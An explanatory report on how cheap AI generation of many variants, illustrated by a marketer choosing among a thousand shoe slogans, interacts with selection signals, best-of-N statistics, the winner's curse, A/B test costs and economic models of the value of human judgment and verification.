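# Mass generation, cheap selection and the value of human judgment

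## Cheap generation and the task of choosing

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code on request. Each further output costs next to nothing, so people who use it for advertising, design, writing or product development can ask for hundreds of versions where they once made a handful. More of their work is then choosing one. Statisticians, economists, computer scientists and marketing researchers have studied how this affects the people who choose and the options they have, and their expectations conflict.

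For example, some years ago a marketer who needed a slogan for a new running shoe would have commissioned ten from an agency, read them, argued with colleagues about two or three, and printed one. Now the marketer can ask a language model for a thousand slogans and have them within minutes, but the company will still print only one.

### Which costs fell and which did not

Drafting used to be expensive. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) cites standard estimates of tens to hundreds of dollars for a single idea in a company, counting meetings, travel and overheads. These estimates are for new product ideas, but agency slogans are unlikely to be much cheaper. Language model providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists $15 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Neon, and Willison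 (2026), a developer who keeps a running record of model prices, gives $40 for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. At about a dozen tokens per slogan, a thousand slogans would cost between 18 and 48 cents. Models often write out some reasoning first, which Google bills at the same rate, so the total may be a few dollars.

Researchers long took 300 words a minute as the normal speed of silent reading, according to *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*. That figure is probably too high.

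One way to test the slogans is an A/B test, which shows different versions to random groups of people and compares how the groups respond. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a common rule of thumb that each version needs n ≈ 16σ²/δ² people, where σ² is the variance of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 1% of people normally click on the shoe advertisement and a marketer wants to detect a rise to 1.1%, then σ² is 0.01 × 0.99 and δ is 0.001, so each slogan needs about 158,000 showings.

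| | Ten slogans | A thousand slogans |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting by people, at $100 each | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Drafting by Gemini 4 Neon, without reasoning | a fifth of a cent | 18 cents |
| Reading each eight-word slogan once | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Possible pairs to compare | 45 | 499,500 |
| Showings for a live test | 1.6 million | 158 million |

A knockout, in which one slogan drops out at each comparison, avoids comparing all half a million pairs but still takes 999 comparisons, or nearly three hours of close attention at ten seconds each. If the campaign gets 200,000 showings a day, the live test takes about eight days for ten slogans and more than two years for a thousand. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe the same problem at Meta, where they built a system for writing and testing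 promotional messages. Every extra candidate uses up traffic, delays the decision and may put a weaker message in front of people.

Terwiesch and colleagues give the usual reason for wanting a thousand slogans, which is that the payoff in this kind of work depends on the best idea rather than the average, because a company can throw the bad ones away. A bigger batch should contain a better best slogan, but the marketer benefits only by finding it.

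### Signals, evaluation and judgment

In this report, a generator is whatever produces the slogans, whether that is the model or the agency before it. Each slogan is a variant, one of several candidate outputs for the same purpose. The selection signal is whatever the marketer uses to choose among variants, such as a creative director's verdict, a click-through rate (the share of showings that lead to a click), or a score from another model. Best-of-N selection means making N variants and keeping the one with the highest score.

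Signal validity, ρ, is the correlation between the selection signal and the quality the marketer wants. At ρ = 1, the top-scoring slogan is the best slogan. At ρ = 0, choosing by score is no better than choosing at random, so the slogan chosen from a thousand is on average no better than a single generated slogan. Between those extremes, the expected gain from a bigger batch grows with ρ.

ρ is hard to measure because nobody can observe the quality they want before launch, and often they can't afterwards either. Consistency is much easier to measure, and people mistake it for validity. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) gives an example from Squoosh, which sells automated reviews of web pages. A panel of repeated model votes picked the likely winners of past A/B tests. Where the panel was unanimous, its picks matched those of an earlier run in all 31 cases that the two runs shared.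 But the unanimous picks identified the actual winners slightly less often than chance would. The sample was small (33 picks), but it is enough to show that a signal can be perfectly repeatable and still useless.

Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, separates activities that ordinary speech lumps together. Evaluation means scoring or ranking variants against a criterion that somebody has already set. Judgment means deciding which criterion matters in the situation, and committing to a choice on that basis. (Hill treats the commitment as a further step, authorisation, in which someone with the right to decide asks whether the grounds are good enough to act on.)

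Ranking the thousand slogans by likely clicks is evaluation, and a person or a machine can do it well or badly. Deciding whether clicks are the right thing to rank by is judgment. The company may care more about shoes sold, or about a reputation among serious runners that a slogan promising free socks would damage, and even a flawless ranking by clicks does not help it decide. In practice, a creative director who picks one slogan is probably doing both at once. The distinction still matters because one activity can become cheap without the other, and because writers on AI use the word "judgment" for either.

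### An expert, an audience or a model

Experts must be paid for their judgment, and they need minutes to assess ten slogans and an afternoon or more to assess a thousand. They don't need traffic or an archive of past results. They may also notice problems that nobody asked about, such as a slogan that resembles a rival's or reads badly in Spanish. It is less clear whether experts can predict how an audience will respond. Dooskin asked 15 of them to pick the winners of real web-page tests. The experts agreed with each other fairly well (Cohen's κ = 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but their agreement with the real outcomes was about zero. This evidence is limited to 15 people and one task, and companies want more from a creative director than forecasts of clicks and purchases.

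Measuring an audience metric, such as the click-through rate, takes traffic and time. According to *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026), it usually requires hundreds of thousands or millions of interactions over an extended period. In the main experiment at Meta, Lee and colleagues sent 50 versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million recipients in three batches. Few companies have that many customers to experiment on, and the researchers say that their conditions may not hold for smaller advertisers. They measured whether people opened the email but do not report purchases, which arrive later and are noisier for each version. A metric like this is an excellent signal for a marketer who wants opens, but its validity as a signal of sales is unknown.

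A model's score costs cents and takes seconds. Dooskin gives a price of about two cents per evaluation, so scoring the thousand slogans would cost $20. The score may come from a general language model prompted for an opinion, or from a reward model trained on past choices or ratings. So far, these cheap scores have been weak predictors of how audiences respond. On 330 real A/B tests, the model in Dooskin's study reached κ = 0.141, barely above chance, and the evidence that it had any skill on the tests with statistically significant winners was inconclusive. The study is more credible because a vendor published it about its own kind of product. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, to predict click rates for headlines from the website Upworthy. Real readers' click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for headlines with a question.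 The model predicted the right direction but a gap of only 0.045 points, less than half the real one.

Meta's model had better data to learn from: past randomized experiments by the same advertiser. Still, the email it ranked first finished 43rd of 50, and the winning email was 19th in its ranking. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a model should help fill the slate, the short list for a costly test, but should not pick the winner. The model's top 30 contained five of the six emails that beat the best human-written one. A random 30 would have contained between three and four on average, so the model was only modestly better than chance as a filter, although it had already guided the writing of the variants.

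The Meta system used all three ways of choosing. A model ranked the candidates, then people reviewed them, and finally a live test determined the choice. Our marketer can do the same on a smaller scale, but has to decide how much to trust each step.

### What people expect to happen

Three questions are central to the research on cases like this one. What happens to the value of expert judgment when anyone can have a thousand drafts? How varied are the drafts? How good is the signal used to select among them, especially once people rely on it more heavily?

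Set diversity, meaning how different the items in a collection are from one another, is easy to overlook because a large collection can seem varied. It is distinct from the novelty of each item. A thousand slogans can all be new and still all be about "going further". Terwiesch and colleagues found roughly this pattern with product ideas. The AI's ideas were individually only a little less novel than people's, but they were clearly more alike as a set. Newer models and better prompts closed much of the gap.

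Economists have long expected that when one ingredient of a product becomes cheaper, people want more of the ingredients that go with it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) apply this to machine prediction in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* and find that it raises the value of judgment as long as judgment is not too difficult. Their later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), distinguishes two kinds of judgment. A better tool always raises the value of being able to spot an opportunity for improvement, so a marketer who notices that runners worry more about injury than speed should benefit from a thousand machine-generated slogans. But it raises the value of knowing which action pays off in a given situation only if people do not cut their own effort too far when they get the tool. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also expect a human bottleneck,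 but in verification, which involves checking what machines have done and taking responsibility for it. They think machines will absorb much of judgment itself.

Others expect evaluation to become as cheap as drafting. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that "competent-looking judgment", by which Lovén means selecting, ranking, attributing and certifying, already costs almost nothing. Most of that list is evaluation in Hill's sense, so part of the disagreement with the economists is about terminology. Hill discusses Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI built to make fast, cheap decisions inside other software. If such models work, Hill suggests, organisations may evaluate far more. A firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions could check them all, and the marketer could score every slogan for clicks, tone, legal risk and resemblance to competitors.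 Hill presents this as a hypothesis and says that nobody has tested it.

Many scores don't necessarily provide much evidence, though. Hill reports a study by Kohli in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes because they made the same mistakes. Human judges can have this problem too, although it is sometimes presented as a defect of machines. Dooskin's 15 human experts were worth about 1.8 independent votes.

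A more pessimistic expectation is that abundance damages the signals and skills people use to choose. Polished work used to be a fair sign of a competent author, and Lovén argues that AI has broken that link by reducing the effort of producing plausible work much faster than the effort of checking it. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Innovating with Generative AI* that people who face too many ideas fall back on shortcuts that put unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. One such shortcut, they argue, is to mistake fluent writing for a good idea. Language models write fluently whether or not the idea is good. But the effect may be smaller than this argument suggests. When Terwiesch and colleagues had an AI rewrite human ideas in its own style, potential customers were about as willing to buy as before.

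The worry about skills will take longer to test, and for now it is a prediction from a model. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become good at checking work by first doing a lot of routine work, so a company that automates its junior jobs will run short of experts later. An agency that no longer pays beginners to write slogans may find in fifteen years that nobody there can recognise a good one.

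These expectations can all be met at once. The shoe company could buy cheap scores for every slogan, pay its one trusted creative director more, and stop hiring trainees.

### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

For any value of ρ, the gain from having a thousand slogans rather than ten can be calculated, but theory alone doesn't determine ρ. Machine-learning experiments often use mathematics or programming problems, where researchers can check each answer and see exactly when a signal goes wrong, but slogans have no correct answers to check against. Controlled experiments with people can show that AI changed what they wrote or chose, though usually in a short and somewhat artificial task. Advertising experiments record the behaviour of millions of real customers, but mostly their clicks.

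Markets for books and images have included machine-made work for years, but there is no comparable market without it, so its effects are hard to isolate. Editors and employers who receive huge numbers of submissions can describe how they cope, but their accounts are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Wages are the closest measure of the price of judgment, but they also change for many other reasons.

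## The statistics of picking the best of many variants

Suppose the marketer's slogans vary in quality roughly as people vary in height, with most near the average and very few far from it. Statisticians call this pattern a normal distribution. Its two parameters are the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures spread. About two thirds of slogans lie within one σ of the mean. In this example, quality is a slogan's long-run click-through rate, with μ = 1% and σ = 0.1 percentage points.

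### The best of N slogans

Start with a marketer who always recognises the best slogan, so that ρ = 1. Let x be a level of quality, counted in standard deviations above the mean, and Φ(x) the chance that a single slogan falls below it. The chance that N independent slogans all fall below it is Φ(x)^N. From this follows the average position of the best one:

M(N) = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of x. The best of N slogans has an expected quality of μ + σM(N). *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) includes a few lines of code for computing the integral. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation M(N) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴ for N up to 100 million, which can be computed on a pocket calculator.

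| Slogans (N) | M(N) | Upper bound √(2 ln N) | Gain at ρ = 0.3 | Gain at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.46σ | 0.92σ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.75σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.97σ | 1.94σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 1.16σ | 2.31σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 1.46σ | 2.92σ |

The best of ten slogans should get a click rate of about 1.15%, and the best of a thousand about 1.32%. A hundred times as many slogans roughly doubles the gain. The gain grows slowly because the bell curve thins out so quickly that each further step up in click rate is much rarer than the last.

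*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses the standard upper bound, M(N) ≤ √(2 ln N). The proof starts from the fact that, for any positive t, the exponential of t times the best value is at most the sum of the exponentials for all N values. That sum averages N·exp(t²/2), so M(N) ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), which gives the bound.

### Choosing by an imperfect signal

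Suppose the marketer chooses by a score whose correlation with quality is ρ. If scores and quality are both normally distributed and linearly related, a slogan that scores one standard deviation above the mean is expected to be only ρσ better than average. The top score is on average M(N) standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain in quality is ρσM(N).

Psychologists who studied hiring worked out most of this before computers could write slogans. Taylor and Russell published tables in 1939 for employers who hire by test score. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for these calculations, gives an example in which half of all applicants would do well in the job. If an employer hires the top fifth on a test with ρ = 0.35, 70% of those hired do well. The same weak test helps more when the employer is more selective. The top scorer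 out of a thousand has a nearly 90% chance of doing well.

Brogden (1949), in *A new coefficient*, cites a 1946 result that a test's correlation with the outcome directly measures how efficiently the test selects, given similar distributions and a straight-line relationship. A test with ρ = 0.6 therefore delivers 60% of the gain from perfect selection. Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for a model that picks among its own answers.

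The value of a better signal is easy to underestimate. A marketer who picks from ten slogans with a ρ of 0.6 gains 0.92σ, almost as much as the 0.97σ gained by one who picks from a thousand with a ρ of 0.3. Matching the gain from a hundred slogans at ρ = 0.6 would take about two million at ρ = 0.3.

Low values of ρ are realistic. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, had 44 students invent products in groups of four. The students produced 443 ideas, and each group ranked the five it thought best. These rankings correlated at less than 0.2 with the ratings of independent judges. The groups ranked only their favourites, which probably differed less in quality than the full set, so the figure may understate how well they could tell good ideas from bad.

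In the same experiment, groups whose members first worked alone had about three times as many ideas as groups that worked together throughout. Their ideas were also better on average, by enough to move an idea about 30 places in a pool of 100. At ρ = 0.2, going from ten ideas to thirty adds only 0.1σ, so the better average probably mattered more than the extra ideas. A rise in μ improves every draft, whether or not anyone can find the best one. This matters for AI too, because Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4's product ideas were better on average than students'.

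The gain is the product of ρ and M(N), so increasing either makes an improvement in the other more valuable. This is the mathematical basis for the claim that abundance makes judgment more valuable. Raising ρ by 0.1 adds 0.15σ for a marketer with ten slogans and 0.32σ for one with a thousand. If the campaign will run for ten million showings and a click is worth a dollar, so that one σ is worth $10,000, the same improvement is worth about $1,500 with ten slogans and $3,200 with a thousand.

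This doesn't support the claim strongly enough. A hundredfold increase in drafts only doubles the value of more accurate selection. That accuracy could also come from a longer live test or a better model, in which case experts wouldn't be paid for it. And a person reading a thousand slogans may choose less carefully than one reading ten. If a creative director's ρ is 0.6 with ten slogans and drops below 0.285 with a thousand, the company would have done better with ten.

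Evaluation and judgment both affect ρ, so the formula also doesn't separate them. Suppose that the company wants sales, and that click rates correlate at 0.5 with sales. If a live test is related to sales only through clicks, its ρ is its correlation with click rates multiplied by 0.5, so more traffic can't raise ρ above 0.5. Better evaluation can bring ρ closer to 0.5, but raising it further takes the judgment to measure sales instead of clicks.

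### When the slogans are alike

So far the slogans have been independent draws, but slogans from one model and one prompt tend to resemble each other. Let r be the correlation in quality between any two slogans in the batch. Each slogan's quality has a part that the whole batch shares, with variance rσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1−r)σ². Choosing within the batch can't improve the shared part, so the gain is multiplied by √(1−r) and becomes ρσ√(1−r)M(N).

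If the quality of the slogans is correlated at r = 0.75, picking the best one gains half as much as it would if they were independent. A perfect judge choosing from 100 such slogans gains 1.25σ, about as much as from six independent ones. Choosing from a thousand gains about as much as choosing from a dozen independent ones.

This assumes that the scorer's errors are as alike as the slogans. If the errors are independent, similar slogans are also harder to tell apart, because their real differences are smaller while the noise is the same size. A signal with ρ = 0.6 among independent slogans has a ρ of 0.35 within this batch. The gain from 100 slogans drops from 1.50σ to 0.44σ, which is less than the gain from three independent slogans.

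One remedy is to vary the brief. With ten slogans from each of ten unrelated briefs, the judge can choose among ten different shared parts. If the briefs are equally promising on average, a perfect judge gains about 2.2σ, compared with 1.25σ when all hundred slogans come from one brief.

Finding r is the hard part, because it measures similarity in quality, whereas researchers who study variety mostly measure similarity in meaning. Girotra and colleagues argue that the two go together, since ideas that meet similar needs in similar ways should be about equally good. They therefore expected groups that worked together throughout to produce ideas of more uniform quality, but did not find strong evidence of this. Two slogans about "going further" can also differ greatly in quality because of one clumsy word. A measured loss of variety therefore can't simply be used as r in the formula.

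### The winner's curse

When many slogans have noisy scores, the one with the highest score is usually good, but error probably raised its score, so its later results will tend to disappoint. This effect is called the "winner's curse", a name that comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. Smith and Winkler described the same effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse* in 2006.

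When three options are equally good, the highest of three unbiased estimates will exceed the truth by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, which is M(3). With thirty equal options the figure is 2.04. Real differences between the options reduce the effect, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the expected disappointment as 0.54 when the three options lie one error standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they lie two apart, replacing the originally published figures of 0.22 and 0.05.

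The size of the curse depends on ρ. If slogan quality has a standard deviation of σ and the score is an unbiased estimate of quality, scores have a larger standard deviation, σ/ρ. On average, the top score is therefore σM(N)/ρ above the mean, but the slogan that earned it is only ρσM(N) above the mean in quality. The ratio of the real lead to the apparent one is ρ², so 36% of the winner's apparent lead is real at ρ = 0.6 and 9% at ρ = 0.3.

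The correction is to shrink every score towards the average:

best estimate = average + ρ² × (score − average)

Suppose the marketer shows each of 100 slogans 10,000 times. Chance moves each measured click rate by about 0.1 percentage points, about as much as the slogans' true rates differ, so ρ² is about a half. The winner will typically show a click rate of 1.35%, but the best estimate of its true rate is 1.18%. If the company's current slogan has a long record at 1.25%, the marketer should keep it, even though the new one's measured rate is higher.

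To shrink the scores, the marketer needs an estimate of ρ², which they can calculate from the test data. The variance from chance is p(1−p)/n for a click rate p and n showings. Subtracting it from the total variance of the measured rates leaves an estimate of the real variance, and ρ² is the real variance divided by the total. This method accounts only for errors from limited traffic, not for clicks being a poor guide to sales.

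Shrinking can change the ranking of slogans only when some have been shown more often than others. For example, a click rate of 1.40% after 5,000 showings shrinks to 1.13%, while a rate of 1.30% after 40,000 showings shrinks to 1.24%, so the second slogan is the better bet.

### How many slogans to make and test

The formulas above leave out costs, so more slogans always help. Personnel psychologists include costs in the Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser framework, which expresses the gain from selection in money and subtracts the cost of testing. Girotra and colleagues credit Dahan and Mendelson (2001) with bringing a similar view to innovation by treating product concepts as random draws from which a company selects.

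If one σ is worth V dollars, and each slogan costs c to make and k to test, the marketer wants the N that maximises

VρM(N) − (c + k)N

The marketer should keep adding slogans until the next one would add less value than it costs. With V = $10,000, ρ = 0.6, and a cost of $120 per slogan ($100 to draft and $20 to test), the best number is 22, because the 22nd slogan adds $123 and the 23rd would add only $117. If a language model cuts the drafting cost to almost nothing, the best number rises to just over 100, and total spending on tests rises from $440 to about $2,100. A thousand slogans still wouldn't be worthwhile, because each one would cost $20 to test.

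Many companies have a fixed amount of traffic rather than a price per test. More slogans then mean fewer showings for each, which lowers ρ. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, ten slogans need about 1.58 million showings between them. Here is what the same traffic achieves when the marketer spreads it over more slogans:

| Slogans | Showings each | ρ | Expected gain | Expected click rate of the winner |
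|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 158,000 | 0.97 | 1.49σ | 1.15% |
| 100 | 15,800 | 0.78 | 1.97σ | 1.20% |
| 1,000 | 1,580 | 0.37 | 1.20σ | 1.12% |

A hundred slogans do best of these three, and a thousand do worse than ten. The A/B rule is for someone who needs to be fairly sure that one version beats another. The marketer only wants a good slogan, and picking the wrong one of two near-equals costs very little, so rougher tests of more slogans pay off up to a point. (Tests that drop weak slogans along the way do better still.)

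A cheap score can help choose which slogans get the expensive test. Suppose a model scores 10,000 slogans at two cents each with a ρ of only 0.3, and the top hundred go on to the $20 test, which has a ρ of 0.6. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, the expected gain is about 2.2σ. Testing a hundred random slogans would gain 1.5σ, so spending $200 on poor scores adds 0.7σ. This added gain is the argument for filling a slate with a weak model, as Meta did. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes 10,000 independent slogans, and a language model given one brief is unlikely to produce them.

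### Where the assumptions fail

The normal curve is convenient, but quality may not follow it. In markets where a few hits earn most of the money, the upper tail is much thicker. If quality follows an exponential distribution, for example, going from ten variants to a thousand more than triples the perfect judge's gain instead of doubling it, which strengthens the case for large batches. Thick tails in the signal's errors weaken that case, because the highest score may then be almost entirely due to error.

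A single ρ can also mislead when a signal is more accurate in one part of the range than in another. Allred, in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, constructs two hypothetical tests, each with a validity of 0.65. On the first, everybody with a high score performs well, while people with low scores may perform well or badly. On the second, only low scores are informative. The first would be excellent for finding one great slogan. The second would be poor at that, although it could still weed out bad ones. Best-of-N selection relies entirely on the top of the range, and a larger N reaches further up, where a ρ measured on ordinary slogans may not hold. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on mathematics problems first rose and then fell as N grew, which could not happen if ρ stayed fixed and positive.

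The formulas also treat quality as one number, which may be good enough for some purposes. Girotra and colleagues had two graduate students rate product ideas for feasibility, novelty, specificity, demand and overall value, and the five ratings were so correlated that one combined score could replace them. But the researchers had thrown out ratings on which the two students clearly disagreed. A slogan can also easily be good for one purpose and bad for another.

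Suppose slogans that attract more clicks tend to do slightly more harm to the shoe company's reputation among serious runners, with a correlation of −0.3 between clicks and reputation. On average, the most-clicked of ten slogans will then be 0.46σ worse for reputation than a typical slogan, and the most-clicked of a thousand will be 0.97σ worse.

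## Economic models of the value of judgment

Two inputs are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, like shoes and socks, and substitutes if more of one makes the other less valuable, like two brands of shoe. In the formula ρσM(N), accurate selection and a large batch are complements because their effects multiply. But the formula takes accuracy as given. Economists also model how hard people work when drafts are cheap, what they stop paying for and which skills they learn. These responses can weaken or reverse the complementarity.

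### Tools, effort and two kinds of judgment

Suppose the shoe company does not know whether runners currently care more about injury or speed, and considers both equally likely. A campaign on the right theme earns $10,000 and one on the wrong theme loses $5,000. Given a forecast, the marketer can think of a suitable campaign with probability α, and otherwise runs none. If forecasts are right 60% of the time, the expected profit is α × (0.6 × $10,000 − 0.4 × $5,000), or $4,000α. If AI raises their accuracy to 90%, the expected profit rises to $8,500α. The better forecasts are worth $900 to a marketer with an α of 0.2 and $3,600 to one with an α of 0.8, so prediction and judgment are complements in this example.

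In their paper on bicycles for the mind, Agrawal and colleagues tell the same story about a doctor who diagnoses a patient and may or may not know a treatment. They call α payoff judgment. They also allow for accuracy taking effort, and for people making less effort when they have a good tool. The doctor's accuracy still rises with AI. A doctor keeps working until the effort of another minute outweighs the benefit. With AI the doctor stops earlier, when another minute would still take little effort, so the last minute must be adding very little. Since extra effort adds less and less as accuracy improves, this can only happen if accuracy is higher than it was without AI.

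In Agrawal and colleagues' general model, a tool can also change the cost of effort, and then the result may not hold. The tool complements payoff judgment only if people succeed more often with it even after cutting their effort. Suppose a success is worth $10,000 and a failure nothing. If the tool raises the marketer's success rate from 60% to 80%, the value of raising α by 0.1 rises from $600 to $800. If the marketer starts skimming and the success rate drops to 50%, that value falls to $500, although the time saved may still leave the marketer better off. In one case they work out in full, the tool's benefit and the drop in effort offset each other, so the value of payoff judgment doesn't change.

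In the model, better tools make opportunity judgment, the ability to spot what to improve next, more valuable. Suppose a marketer spots a further improvement to a campaign with probability γ each time they look, and stops when they see none. They make γ/(1 − γ) improvements on average, which is one if γ is 0.5 and four if γ is 0.8. A tool that raises the net benefit of each improvement from $100 to $150 is therefore worth $50 to the weaker marketer and $200 to the stronger one.

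This result assumes that the tool does not change γ. A language model that also suggests what to improve could raise both marketers' γ to 0.8, and the stronger one would lose their advantage. Catalini and colleagues raise roughly this objection, arguing that AI systems that plan and act for themselves take over the judgment that only people supply in the bicycle model.

There is little direct evidence, because few studies measure implementation and judgment separately. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment by Roldán-Monés in which ChatGPT helped weaker university debaters become clearer and helped stronger ones become more credible and better at refutation. This fits their model if clarity depends on implementation and refutation depends on judgment, but the experiment did not test that assumption.

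The model also implies that full automation may become less attractive as tools improve, because a better tool makes each of a person's improvements more valuable. Agrawal and colleagues assume that an automated system's judgment is at best as good as a person's, because somebody has to specify it in advance. If the system spots improvements with a probability of 0.6 and the person with 0.8, the system makes 1.5 improvements on average and the person makes four. However, the model has a single agent and leaves out scale. This is a serious omission for slogans, because a company can run an automated process a thousand times and keep the best result.

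### Judgment in a search over many candidates

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, directly model a search over many candidates. In their model, scientists find a question, combine existing ideas into a possible answer, generate designs and test them. A research team's overall productivity is its productivity at each of these four stages multiplied together.

People use judgment to decide which combinations of ideas to explore and when one is good enough to pursue, since ten ideas can combine in 1,023 ways and thirty in more than a billion. AI helps most with designs, such as molecules that might bind to a protein. If one in fifty of its suggestions works, instead of one in a thousand, the team needs about 50 tests instead of 1,000 to find one that works. But one molecule may be more effective and another safer, so somebody still has to decide how much safety to give up.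 The marketer makes similar decisions about which brief to use, how good a slogan must be and how many clicks would justify a slightly worse reputation.

Because the stages multiply, a twentyfold improvement in design makes an improvement in choosing questions twenty times as valuable. Human judgment gains a large role from this only if AI does not become equally good at choosing questions. The researchers assume that judgment across the full range of scientific tasks will remain hard for AI for about ten years, but there is reason to doubt this in their own chapter. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require guessing a hidden rule, AI scores rose from the low single digits at its launch in 2025 to 54.2% by January 2026, compared with a baseline of 60% for an individual human. The researchers expected a gap to persist across the wider range of things that people judge well.

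Selection is also easier in their model than in marketing, because a test settles whether a design works, which amounts to a ρ of 1. Cheap candidates then save time and money, with no risk of picking one that only looks good.

### When evaluation becomes cheap as well

A 2026 paper by Cao, Zhu, Shen and Xiao, which Hill summarises, describes a "discernment gap" in companies, where AI now produces plausible work faster than existing review procedures can sort it. These procedures, such as occasional meetings and expert gatekeepers, date from a time when there was less to review.

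Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for this kind of pressure:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × (staff time available ÷ staff time needed)

Here m is the share of checking that software can do, and the formula applies when staff time is short. Suppose m is 0.2 and staff have time for half of the rest, so that 60% of the checking gets done. If the number of slogans doubles but staff time stays the same, that share drops to 40%. If m were 0.9, the same doubling would lower the share only from 95% to 92.5%. The discernment gap is severe where m is low and almost disappears where m is close to 1.

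Hill accepts that there is a gap today and asks what happens if machines close it. Hill distinguishes between prediction (such as estimating how many people will click on a slogan), evaluation, judgment and authorisation (the final go-ahead). Software could make prediction and evaluation almost free without making judgment or authorisation any cheaper.

Hill hypothesizes that companies would then evaluate far more. The hypothesis is named after William Stanley Jevons, the economist associated with the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Hill's hypothesis requires a large fall in cost, plenty of unmet demand for evaluation, and other costs low enough not to cancel out the saving. A model's score may cost two cents, but somebody still has to write the criteria, gather the evidence and deal with unclear cases.

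This could even give people more work. Suppose a company's staff used to review 100 advertisements a month. If a model now scores 10,000 and refers 3% to staff, they review 300, but if it refers only 0.5%, they review 50. Hill presents the increase as a deduction rather than a finding, and the referral rate could be above or below the 1% that would leave the staff's workload unchanged.

Cheap evaluation is most plausible where a check has a clear right answer, such as whether a slogan fits on a banner or contains a banned word. Fahn and Li argue that nobody can formally verify strategy, policy analysis or much of software design. They add that people check less carefully when they believe a system has already checked. If so, raising m can lower the quality of the remaining human checks, an effect that Gan's formula does not capture. *The Verification Shift*, a 2026 brief from the University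 of Hong Kong, recommends keeping scarce experts for the outputs where mistakes would do the most harm.

Lovén thinks that competent-looking judgment is already abundant and that its scarce complements are verification, legitimacy and a reliable record of where work came from. If so, a creative director's approval might be valuable mainly because clients trust it, even if a model would have picked the same slogan.

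### How markets could erode expertise

The models discussed so far take the supply of competent evaluators as given. Wenjun Cao (not the Cao who wrote about the discernment gap) argues in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) that markets could shrink that supply. The argument concerns skills that people build by working on problems for years.

Imagine a buyer of advertising copy who receives some pieces from skilled writers and others from people who mostly pass on AI output. Inspecting a piece closely enough to tell which it is costs c, and is worthwhile if

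g × Δq ≥ c

where g, between 0 and 1, is how reliably inspection separates the two kinds, and Δq is the difference in their value. Suppose a skilled piece is worth $200, an AI piece $100, and inspection costs $40. If g is 0.5, inspection brings in $50 and the buyer inspects. As AI copy comes to look more like skilled copy, g falls. At 0.3, inspection brings in only $30 and the buyer stops.

The buyer then pays everyone the average value. If 60% of pieces are skilled, that is $160. Skilled writers whose costs are higher than $160 leave, which lowers the average, so more of them leave. When the skilled share falls to 40%, the price is $140, and a skilled writer who needs $150 to cover their costs has to leave, although an informed buyer would have paid up to $200. Economists call this adverse selection. Cao adds that evaluators come from among experienced producers. As these producers become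 rarer, inspection gets more expensive and more buyers stop inspecting.

Higher stakes can stop the process. Cao argues that lawyers still check AI-drafted briefs because courts have punished lawyers who filed invented citations. For most other work, the conclusion depends on premises that are open to question.

One premise is that skilled human work is worth more. As AI improves, Δq may shrink along with g, so the buyer would lose little by not inspecting. Cao accepts that replacing people may be efficient if the quality really is equal and the product is for final consumption. But Cao thinks knowledge is different because research feeds into later research and the training of future models. Cao therefore doubts that it would be enough for skilled work to survive as a luxury, as handwoven cloth did. This concern probably applies less to slogans since, like cloth, they feed less into later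 work.

The price formula is also doubtful. Under it, a seller who spends $1 producing AI copy receives at least $100 for it, but competition between such sellers should push the price far below that. If the price fell to $1, a buyer would gain $99 from AI copy and at most $50 from a skilled writer who charges $150. The buyer would choose the AI copy even if they could tell the two apart perfectly, so the better verification that Cao recommends would not save the skilled writer.

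Buyers may also have better information than the model assumes. A marketer who can run a live test can measure how a slogan performs without knowing who wrote it. A client can check a few pieces from an agency and then rely on its reputation. Cao acknowledges that reputation, licensing and subsidies may keep some skilled producers in the market. Cao's simple threshold also does not depend on how common skilled work is. A buyer who believes that 99% of pieces are skilled has little reason to check, but may start checking when the share drops to half, which would slow the decline.

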